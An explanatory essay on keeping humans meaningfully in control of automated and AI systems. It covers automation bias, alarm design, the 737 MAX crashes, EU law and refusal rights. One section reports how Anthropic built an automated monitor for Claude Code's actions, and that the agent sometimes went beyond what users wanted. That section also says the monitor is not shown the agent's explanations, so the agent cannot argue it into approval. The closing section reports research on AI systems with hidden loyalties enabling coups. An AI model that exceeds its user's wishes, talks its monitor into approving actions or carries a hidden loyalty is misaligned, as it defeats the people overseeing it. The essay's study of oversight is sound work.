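Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating an industrial plant can add to its operators' problems instead of removing them. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate everything they can, which leaves the operators with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. These are often an arbitrary collection, and nobody has thought much about how to support the operators in doing them.

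Operators usually have to check that the automatic system is working and take over when it isn't. Taking over requires the skill to control the plant and the knowledge to diagnose what has gone wrong. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level in a few smooth steps, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to keep correcting. But Bainbridge pointed out that physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years only monitoring may now perform like a beginner. Operators are also most likely to have to take over when something unusual has happened, which requires more skill than normal.

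Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Designers can add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice if it fails. If designers chose a computer because it decides faster or weighs more factors than a person can, the operator can't check each decision in real time. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automatic systems may need the largest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

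Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) adds that people need time to switch from monitoring to controlling. Many years after Bainbridge's paper, Strauch published a review with the same title, *Ironies of Automation*, and judged the problems still unresolved.

Losing manual skill matters less for an operator who only has to press a "cancel" button, but diagnosis matters just as much because the operator still has to work out whether the machine is wrong.

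### Three experiments on following bad advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. Participants compared features such as wing-tip shape with a guide. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice labelled as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

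Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. With AI advice, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised the rate by less than two percentage points.

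These figures measure how willing participants were to change an answer, and changing it is sensible when the advice is right. Participants also had good reason to want help. In the practice rounds, with no time limit and nothing hidden, they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, barely better than guessing.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%. In trials where the AI was wrong, the rates were about 8% and 18% after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

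Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training, including training with AI, may explain the difference, but they didn't test this. The cadets were better at the task from the start, getting 77% correct in practice compared with the public's 52%. They also took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did, and volunteered in return for a small amount of course credit.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would mean that cadets were no better at accepting good advice. But this figure may include trials in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer, since the number of trials analysed is about what one would expect if every easier round with AI advice were counted. If so, many of the supposed rejections came from people who were already right and had nothing to change.

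In an experiment for an undergraduate thesis, 113 people faced a situation more like Petrov's. Each read about five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea, with 105 seconds per crisis to study 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment that supposedly came from an AI using the same indicators. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. In the fifth, the indicators looked fairly calm, but the AI assessment gave a 67% chance of attack and recommended a strike.

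| Group | Share that launched in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% |
| AI that had been reliable in the first four crises | 31.4% |
| AI that had made one obvious error in the first four crises | 9.1% |

The percentages correspond to only about 3 people out of 34, 11 out of 35 and 4 out of 44, so another sample could produce a much smaller or larger gap. The study also had no group that received the same advice from a person, so it can't show whether participants were deferring to a machine or to any adviser with a good record.

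### How far a survey resembles an alarm

A survey captures some features of a real alarm, such as time pressure and advice that contradicts other evidence, but leaves out most of the consequences. A participant who launches an imaginary missile loses nothing and may be curious to see what happens. Most of the thesis participants also said they had no relevant expertise. Real officers would probably take more care, but they would also be frightened and short of sleep.

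The experiments also differ from real use in the machine's track record. In the aircraft studies the advice was wrong about half the time, which no organisation would accept from a real system. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. An officer may have watched a warning system work correctly for years, while the thesis participants had seen four results. People might therefore defer more to real systems than they did in these experiments.

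Real officers can also telephone someone, look at another sensor or wait, as American officers did in 1979 and 1980. The experiments are much more useful for comparing designs, such as practice with and without a visible failure, than for predicting what share of officers would believe a false alarm.

### When a person and an AI do worse together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that each measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. It reports each difference as Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

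On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made its results worse (*g* = −0.54).

One experiment in the review shows both patterns. The AI was 73% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, and together they reached 69%. At classifying pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

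Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise with newer experiments on generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code.

| | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons with people alone | 370 | 1,955 |
| People with AI, against people alone | *g* = 0.64 | *g* = 0.53 |
| Comparisons with the better of the two | 370 | 171 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two | *g* = −0.23 | *g* = −0.35 |
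| Explanations from the AI | No significant effect | Larger gain over people alone |
| Dividing the task between person and AI | No significant effect | Better on both comparisons |

The two reviews share almost no studies, so the newer one is a second test of the main result, although the same team did both. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers in 2026, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The findings on explanations and divided tasks are exploratory. Experiments that divided the work may have differed from the others in ways that also improved performance.

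These averages can't settle whether a dangerous system should have a human override. They mostly weight all errors equally, while a designer may accept ten needless delays to prevent one wrongful launch. Few of the experiments involved a machine that is nearly always right but occasionally makes a disastrous error. Still, the reviews undermine the assumption that adding a person always helps. A designer should expect a person to improve a good machine's decisions only if that person judges the cases they are given better than the machine does, or has evidence the machine lacks.

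### Choosing what to show

Displaying raw sensor readings beside the machine's conclusion gives the person grounds to disagree with it. The best evidence is the false alarms of June 1980, when officers could see on the same boards that the sensors had detected nothing. But the thesis participants could see the indicators behind the AI's assessment, and nearly a third of those with a reliable AI still followed its recommendation. The crew of the Vincennes also had the correct altitude on a small screen and misread it.

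The display should therefore make contradictions obvious. If the machine's conclusion is "missile attack", the screen can list what an attack should look like on each sensor, what each sensor shows now, and whether it is working. An operator with three minutes can check a list like this, but probably can't search through 25 unsorted indicators.

The evidence that stating the machine's uncertainty helps people is weak. The 2024 review found no significant effect from showing people how confident the AI was. In the West Point experiment, the cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, even though the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. A statement of confidence helps only if it is accurate, and "97% confident" is misleading if half the alerts marked that way are false. The designer can check how often past alerts marked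 97% were real, but for events that have never happened, there are no such alerts.

Specific warnings may work better than a single number. A warning such as "One of the two sensors has been out of service since 02:10" gives an operator a reason for doubt and something to investigate.

Explanations have a mixed record. The 2024 review found no significant benefit, while the 2026 review linked them to better performance than people achieved alone. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, and that prompting people to verify the output independently works better. An explanation can expose bad reasoning, for example by showing that a gas alarm relied on a detector known to be faulty. But an explanation from the same system that raised the alert isn't independent evidence, and if the alert is wrong, a fluent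 explanation may make it more convincing.

Another option is to have people record their own judgement before they see the machine's. This stops the machine's answer from becoming their starting point, and leaves a record of how often they would have been right alone. In both aircraft experiments, everyone answered before receiving advice, so neither can show whether this order helps. Some other experiments have found that making people think first reduces overreliance on AI, although participants tend to dislike the extra effort.

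It is harder for people to make their own judgment before seeing the machine's when an alert draws their attention to the case. A designer can still show the readings first and hold back the machine's probability until the operator has entered "real", "false" or "unsure". If this takes 20 seconds, a doctor, a fraud investigator or an operator with three minutes has time for it, but a pilot who has to respond within five seconds does not. The system should accept "unsure" as a valid answer, or people will guess.

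### Practising with a machine that fails

In the thesis experiment, seeing the AI make one obvious error brought the launch rate back to about the level of people without AI. That is a large effect for so little training, and it is consistent with Apollo 11, whose controllers had already mishandled a similar alarm in a simulation. But the fifth crisis tested only whether participants would reject bad advice, not whether they would still follow good advice. Training that makes people distrust every alert would lead them to miss real threats instead of acting on false ones.

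Practice should therefore include correct alerts that look doubtful as well as false ones that look convincing. It should also cover different kinds of failure, because the next fault may look nothing like the last, as in 1979 and 1980. Bainbridge noted that unforeseen faults can't be simulated, so operators need general strategies for diagnosis as well as responses to known failures. She also suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift to maintain skills that fade. Supervisors can also insert known errors into live work to train and test operators.

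### The Boeing 737 MAX: a switch without an explanation

Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX had a working cut-off for the system that caused two crashes, but Boeing had not told them that the system existed. The system, called MCAS, pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. It relied on one sensor at a time, and a false reading could activate it repeatedly. The cut-off was two switches between the pilots' seats, which cut power to the motor that moved the tail.

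On 29 October 2018, soon after Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta, a faulty sensor set off MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down. The pilots also faced a shaking control column and warnings that their speed and altitude readings disagreed. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times using a switch on his control column, but each time it started again. Neither pilot used the cut-off switches, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard. A different crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft the day before. They used the switches and landed safely, apparently helped by a third pilot travelling in the cockpit.

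Boeing assumed that pilots wouldn't need to know about MCAS, because its failure would look like a runaway motor, for which they already had a procedure. But a runaway motor usually runs continuously, while MCAS stopped and started. Boeing expected pilots to respond within about four seconds, though one of its test pilots had taken more than ten in a 2012 simulator session. US accident investigators found that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to the tail movement without the other warnings that a bad sensor would set off.

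After the crash, Boeing reminded pilots of the procedure and described the symptoms. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 faced the same failure and did use the switches, within about a minute of the first nose-down movement. By then the tail was badly out of position and the aircraft was flying very fast. With the motor disconnected, the pilots had to turn a wheel by hand, but the force of the air made it too hard to move. They apparently restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people aboard died.

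The Lion Air pilots had working cut-off switches but did not know which automatic function they had to stop. The Ethiopian crew knew much more, but the switches only prevented further movement and did not undo what MCAS had already done. Anyone designing a cut-off therefore has to tell its users which automatic functions it stops, how to recognise a failure of each one among other warnings, how soon to act and how to recover afterwards, and users should practise the whole sequence. When regulators let the aircraft fly again, they required simulator training, and Boeing had changed MCAS to compare two sensors and act only once each time they indicated a problem. The software changes did more than training could, because they reduced how often pilots would need the switches and how much damage MCAS could do before they used them.

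### How many alerts one person can check

Even a well-informed operator needs time to check each alarm. Suppose the gas plant's operator can spare 30 minutes an hour and needs three minutes to check an alarm properly. That allows ten checks an hour. If 40 alarms arrive in an hour, the operator must either spend only 45 seconds on each or ignore three-quarters of them.

Industrial guidelines treat an average of about one alarm every ten minutes as manageable, and more than ten in ten minutes as a flood. At the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, two operators received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before an explosion in July 1994. That is about one every two and a half seconds, too fast for them to consider each alarm however it was displayed.

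A limit on alarms per hour works as a design target, but meeting it badly can hide real events. Software that drops every alarm after the tenth in an hour will drop the most during an emergency. It is safer to combine alarms that have the same cause, remove those that require no action, and let the machine take reversible steps without approval. If too many alarms remain, the plant needs more operators. The case for a limit rests more on arithmetic and on accidents like Milford Haven than on controlled experiments.

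### Approving an AI agent's requests

Software developers who use AI agents now face the same problem of volume. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, writes programs, edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. By default, it originally asked permission for each of these actions, which could mean hundreds of requests a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%.

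As with dismissed hospital alerts, a high approval rate does not prove carelessness, since most requests are probably harmless. To find out whether people were checking the requests, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it.

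The testers blocked only 13.6% of dangerous commands. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

Adding the testers' judgement to the automated check would have gained very little. The software missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those (5%), compared with about 15% of the ones it blocked. Together, they would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands. The testers tended to miss the same commands as the software, so they added less than an independent reviewer with the same overall success rate would have.

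Anthropic ran this study while preparing to make auto mode the default, and it has a commercial interest in letting its agents work with fewer interruptions. The testers worked in an artificial environment where deleting a database would have had no consequences for them, and people protecting their own work might be more careful. But Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm.

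In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted, the automated check let 17% through. Anthropic acknowledged that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe, but points out that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

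The software check receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed these so that the agent could not persuade the check to approve an action. It also found that including them, together with the results of earlier commands, made the check worse at catching actions that went too far. Although this test involved software rather than people, it is another reason to show reviewers the proposed action before the machine's argument for it.

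#### From approving to interrupting

As users gain experience, they approve fewer actions individually. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and this share rises above 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent) compared with 5% for new users. They seem to be moving from approving each step (human in the loop) to watching and stepping in (human on the loop).

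Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) attributes part of the change to steadily growing trust. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This could mean that the agent improved or that people paid less attention, and the count doesn't show which. The figures on interruptions also don't show how many prevented harm, since a user may stop an agent that is slow or has misunderstood the task.

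People look more closely when an agent asks them to approve a plan than when it asks them to approve a single action. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of requests for a single action. Many of the plan rejections are probably about preference rather than danger, but they show that the user has read the plan and formed an opinion. A plan also states the purpose of the work, which a single command often does not. Approving a plan can't replace checking the actions, though, because an agent may depart from the plan or carry it out in a harmful way.

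These findings support asking a person who faces hundreds of requests to approve the plan, letting software check routine actions, and sending the person only the few that are irreversible or that the software can't settle. Auto mode does part of this by returning to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. With fewer requests, the person has time to think about each one, but Bainbridge's problem returns, because someone who sees only the rare difficult cases gets little practice and may have lost track of what the agent was doing. Each request should therefore explain what led up to it, what the action would change and whether anyone could undo it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and its results suggest doing so before they have answered 50 routine requests.

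## Giving the person the authority to refuse

An operator with good evidence and enough time may still follow an alert they believe is false, because they could lose their job for refusing. Whether people use their authority to refuse depends largely on what has happened to others who refused.

### Why blame favours following the machine

An operator who follows a false alarm can usually cite the procedure in their defence, as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could, but one who dismisses a real alert cannot. Even a correct refusal can get an operator into trouble, as it did Petrov.

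Suppose an operator gets one unit of blame for following a false alarm and 100 for dismissing a real alert. The operator can then expect less blame for complying than for refusing whenever the alert has more than about a 1% chance of being real. If the employer considers the two errors equally bad, it would want the operator to refuse whenever that chance is below 50%. The operator will therefore follow many alerts that the employer would want them to refuse.

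Now suppose that anyone who refuses also has to write a justification, which adds a burden of half a unit in time and scrutiny. The operator's threshold falls to about 0.5%. If the burden is more than one unit, complying is safer for the operator even when they are certain that the alarm is false.

Experiments with mock jurors suggest that people sometimes judge disagreeing with a machine more harshly than agreeing with it. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge doctors whose patients had been harmed after an AI system gave advice. When the system recommended standard treatment, participants judged doctors more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended unusual treatment, participants did not judge doctors more favourably for rejecting the advice.

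In a 2025 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, participants judged a case in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed. Nearly three-quarters sided with the patient if an AI system had flagged the bleed, compared with about half if the AI had missed it too. Real jurors hear evidence and argue with one another, so their verdicts may differ. The patients in both experiments were harmed, so neither experiment tested how people treat a doctor who was right to disagree with the AI.

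Employers can also discourage refusal by setting targets. In 2023 the health news site STAT reported that a UnitedHealth subsidiary used software to predict how long older patients would need rehabilitation, and told staff to keep stays within 1% of the predictions. The company said the software guided staff and did not make coverage decisions. But an employee with a target like this can rarely disagree with the software, even if their job description allows it.

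Requiring reasons only from people who disagree has a similar effect. Under a 2011 Kentucky law, judges had to give a reason for demanding money bail from a defendant whom a scoring system rated as low or moderate risk, but not for following the recommendation. Such a rule can deter careless departures, but it makes agreement easier and leaves no record of why people followed bad advice. An employer could instead ask for reasons in a random sample of decisions, including both those that follow the recommendation and those that depart from it.

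### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) introduces the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the public blames an operator for a failure that the operator had little power to prevent. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the moral and legal blame, which protects the technological system. An organisation may create one deliberately or by accident.

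Elish's account of Three Mile Island includes the actions of people who were not at the controls that night. Two days before the accident, workers had left valves closed after a routine test, and no indicator in the control room showed the mistake. Plant managers had known for weeks about a pipe that kept clogging but chose not to shut the reactor down. They had also told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money. Yet within two weeks the Los Angeles Times ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". An Associated Press report on the official findings mentioned the poor design of control rooms only at the end.

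Elish also criticises the Kemeny commission for writing that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". This is a little unfair, because the commission explained that it was also criticising the people who built, managed and regulated the plant. But a newspaper reader could easily take "human failures" to mean the operators.

A more recent case supports the idea but also shows its limits. In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. Federal investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had also designed the system to delay hard braking after detecting an emergency, and relied on the safety driver to intervene. Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for charging the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in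 2023 and received three years' probation.

The driver had been looking at her phone, so she deserved part of the blame. The objection is that she bore too much of it, since Uber had chosen the software, the braking rule and a monitoring job that people do badly. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad et al., 2020) found that this pattern is common. When a human and a car shared control and both made errors, participants blamed the human more than the car.

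Operators who could never be blamed would have one less reason to take care. A better rule, based on Sterz and colleagues' conditions, is to hold people responsible to the extent that they could understand the situation and change the outcome. Without such a rule, a company can add a person to an automated system mainly to have someone to blame. That person then has a strong incentive to choose whichever action is easiest to defend afterwards, usually the one the machine recommended.

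### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed law on the subject. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess applications for public benefits or serve as safety components in the supply of gas, water or electricity. Article 14 requires a system's provider, usually the company that develops it, to make effective human oversight possible. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

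- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it safely with a button or a similar procedure

These abilities cover most of what Sterz and colleagues call causal power and epistemic access, but not the operator's intentions, which a production bonus can distort.

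Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that searches for a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum, which include some of the technology's main uses. The rule also lets both people look at the same pair of images, so they may make the same mistake.

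Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Gaube and colleagues similarly argue that organisations have to designate people for oversight, train them, and give them enough time and clear responsibilities, because oversight does not arise incidentally. A deployer that breaks Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

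The Act does not define "authority" or expressly forbid employers from punishing someone for an override, but it does extend the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches. An employee who reports that the overseers have no real authority is therefore better protected than an overseer who stops the system and turns out to be wrong.

Bauer (2026) points out in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that Article 14 requires a capability, but inspectors can mostly see only procedure, such as a record that somebody received training. Bauer cites a study in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. A training certificate would not reveal that bias. Bauer runs a compliance firm and so has a commercial interest in the problem, but the distinction between a record and an ability is sound.

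#### The postponed dates

Most of the duties on high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national enforcement bodies were not ready. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields, such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services
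- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law

According to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, the Act's core requirements are unchanged. But the European Union weakened a separate duty that covers all AI systems. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently, and now have to take measures to help them develop that understanding.

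Liability law may do more than the Act to move blame away from the operator. Bauer notes that EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a revised Product Liability Directive. The directive will require manufacturers to disclose evidence and will, in some cases, let courts presume that a product was defective. This will make it easier for an injured person to pursue the manufacturer.

### Whether a powerless reviewer counts

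Bauer reads the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, as saying that a reviewer who cannot overturn the output does not take a system out of the high-risk class. On this reading, a company could not avoid these duties by adding a person who can only approve what the system recommends.

That test does not appear in the draft's sections on human involvement and exemptions, which are stricter in one respect. The European Commission writes that human involvement "has no effect" on whether a system's purpose places it in the high-risk class. A system that evaluates benefit claims would therefore remain high-risk even if a reviewer had full power to reject its advice. Providers can claim an exemption for certain limited tasks, such as sorting forms into folders, but not "simply by adding" a requirement for human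 involvement.

One of these exemptions does depend on the quality of the review. It covers software that compares completed human decisions with past patterns, for example to find inconsistencies in a teacher's marking. Nobody may use its output to change a decision without "proper" human review, which the Commission interprets as meaningful and comprehensive. The reviewer must consider the evidence behind the original decision as well as the software's output. The software must also supply information about each discrepancy, because a flag alone doesn't give the reviewer enough to judge it.

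The European Commission says that the guidelines are not binding and that it will publish others on how to meet the high-risk requirements. Those may include more detail on what authority an overseer needs.

The test that Bauer describes is much clearer in data-protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. Under guidelines that Europe's data-protection regulators have endorsed, a company can't avoid the rule by having an employee click "approve". Someone with the authority and competence to change the decision must provide meaningful oversight.

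Courts have applied the same idea. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court found that human involvement in Uber's dismissal of drivers for suspected fraud was little more than symbolic. Later that year, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a German agency that calculated credit scores for banks. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on the score, even though the bank makes the final choice.

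| | AI Act | GDPR, Article 22 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | High-risk AI systems | Significant automated decisions about individuals |
| Effect of adding a reviewer | The duties still apply | The article stops applying if the review is meaningful |
| Power the reviewer needs | To disregard, override or reverse the output | To change the decision |
| A fixed formula like Robodebt's | Probably not covered | Covered |

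The last row of the table matters because a harmful system can be very simple. The AI Act covers software that infers how to produce its output, and a formula for averaging income probably does not do that. GDPR has no such requirement. An organisation should therefore check both laws, even if it does not think of its software as AI.

### Military orders and false alarms

The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it would not protect a missile-warning officer. Armed forces require their members to obey lawful orders and to refuse manifestly unlawful ones. Under the American *Manual for Courts-Martial*, a subordinate disobeys an order to perform a military duty at their own peril, because courts may infer that the order was lawful. This inference does not apply to a "patently illegal order", such as one to commit a crime.

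An order that rests on a false alarm usually isn't patently illegal. Suppose a president believes missiles are on their way and orders an attack on the enemy's remaining missile bases. The launch crew receives a correctly authenticated order, which might be lawful if the attack were real. Nothing in the order shows that the warning came from a test tape. A crew member who suspects a mistake has no duty to refuse, and could face a court martial for refusing.

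In 2017, General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, said that he would tell the president if an order was illegal and that they would look for lawful options. That assurance covers illegal orders, but not orders based on an honest mistake about whether an attack is under way. Some lawyers argue that many nuclear strikes would be unlawful because they would kill so many civilians. If they are right, an officer might have a duty to refuse, but that duty would apply whether the warning was true or false.

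#### Harold Hering's question

Major Harold Hering was training to launch Minuteman missiles in 1973 when he asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from training, and a board of inquiry recommended his discharge for failing to show acceptable qualities of leadership. The Air Force argued that a launch officer did not need to know the answer. Hering said he did, because he was a human being. He lost his appeal and left the service.

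A launch crew can use codes to confirm that an order is authentic, but not that the president is sane or the warning is true. One crew's refusal also might not have prevented a launch. Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, explained that five crews controlled each squadron of missiles and that any two could launch them, even if the other three refused.

The Air Force had a serious argument. Deterrence is weaker if an enemy thinks launch crews might hesitate, and officers who judge the president's reasons take a decision away from an elected leader. A crew in an underground capsule also knows almost nothing about the attack, so its refusal would be little better than a guess.

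This suggests giving the officers who assess the warning the authority to refuse, because they can compare the sensors. Their duties should explicitly include reporting that they do not believe an alert, since doing so as part of the job takes much less courage than disobeying an order. The officers of June 1980 did not disobey anyone when they said the data were false.

#### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot. The current version dates from January 2023, and OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon still cited it in February 2026. Anyone working on such a weapon should check for later amendments.

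The directive helps operators by requiring controls that trained people can readily understand, feedback on the system's status, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. It also requires a weapon to stop or request further instructions if it cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended.

The directive generally requires senior officials to approve new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts some defensive systems that people supervise, including those that protect a base from attacks too fast or numerous for manual control. Patriot's automatic mode would probably be exempt, although it shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. The directive does not specifically protect an operator who stops an attack on a target that later proves hostile.

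### Protections that people use

Industrial workers have a firmer right to refuse. In 1974, two maintenance workers at a Whirlpool factory in Ohio refused to step onto a wire screen high above the floor. A colleague had fallen through it to his death less than two weeks before. The company sent them home, withheld six hours' pay and reprimanded them in writing. In 1980 the US Supreme Court upheld the regulation that protected them.

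American workers can rely on that regulation if they reasonably fear death or serious injury, have no reasonable alternative and lack time to call an inspector. They should also, where possible, have asked the employer to fix the danger. They do not have to prove afterwards that an accident would have happened. An override policy could protect operators in the same way, by judging a refusal by what they could reasonably have known at the time.

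US offshore rules go further and give everyone on an oil platform the authority to stop or decline work that creates an imminent danger, "without fear of reprisal". Regulators introduced this requirement after the 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which killed 11 people. Company policy had already given the rig's workers stop-work authority, but it was of little use because they did not recognise the danger. Before the explosion, a pressure test showed that the well was not sealed, and the crew accepted a mistaken explanation for the reading and carried on.

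People also hesitate even when they recognise a problem. Weber and colleagues' 2018 study of stop-work decisions takes its title from a worker's remark, *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*. In aviation, airlines tell pilots to abandon a landing if the aircraft's speed, height or position is outside set limits near the runway, and many promise not to punish pilots who do so. Yet the Flight Safety Foundation found that pilots abandoned only about 3% of approaches outside those limits. Most of the rest ended safely, which probably taught pilots that they could ignore the rule.

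Toyota's production lines are the best-known example of a stop control that workers use routinely. A worker who notices a defect pulls a cord to call a team leader, and the line stops only if they cannot solve the problem before the car reaches a fixed point. According to a widely repeated comparison from the 2000s, workers pulled the cord about 2,000 times a week in Toyota's Kentucky factory and twice a week in a Ford factory that had also installed cords. The two companies may have counted differently, but the gap is large enough to suggest that installing cords was not enough to get workers to use them.

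The cord is easy to use because pulling it brings help, a mistaken pull does little harm, and workers pull it so often that nobody stands out for doing so. A hospital or control room could copy this with a button that pauses an action and calls a colleague. This would be harder in missile warning, where alerts that call for such a decision are too rare for people to form the habit.

#### Clinicians who disagree with software

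Recent American laws on medical AI mostly require a clinician to make or check a decision, and say less about what happens to one who disagrees:

- California has since January 2025 required a licensed physician or other qualified professional, rather than software, to decide whether an insurer may refuse treatment as medically unnecessary.
- Arizona has since July 2026 required an insurer's medical director to review such refusals individually and use independent judgement.
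- Texas has since September 2025 required practitioners who use AI in diagnosis to review the records it creates.

These laws make it harder for an insurer or hospital to leave the decision to a machine. They could also create a moral crumple zone, because a doctor who has to sign hundreds of refusals a day becomes responsible for all of them without time to read any. A protective law would also need to limit the workload and forbid employers from punishing reasonable disagreement.

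Texas's older "safe harbor" law for nurses is a useful model. A nurse who believes in good faith that an assignment would violate their duty to a patient can ask for a review by other nurses, and the law bars the employer from retaliating. A nurse could plausibly use it if a hospital insisted on following a software recommendation that seemed dangerous, though the law was not written for AI.

### Refusal as a check on those in command

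The protections described so far help correct mistakes. Refusal can also stop people in power from doing something wrong on purpose. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building. The coup's leaders had the authority to give orders but could not make enough people carry them out, and the coup collapsed within days.

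Anyone who wants to seize power has historically needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that automation could remove this obstacle. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group could act without them. A leader might openly make military systems loyal to one person, or a developer might hide such a loyalty in the software.

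Davidson and colleagues propose building some of this power to refuse into AI systems, which would follow the law and refuse to help with a coup. Independent experts would check the systems for hidden loyalties. This might work better than relying on frightened soldiers, but the people who control the software could remove the restriction, and inspectors might not find a well-hidden loyalty.

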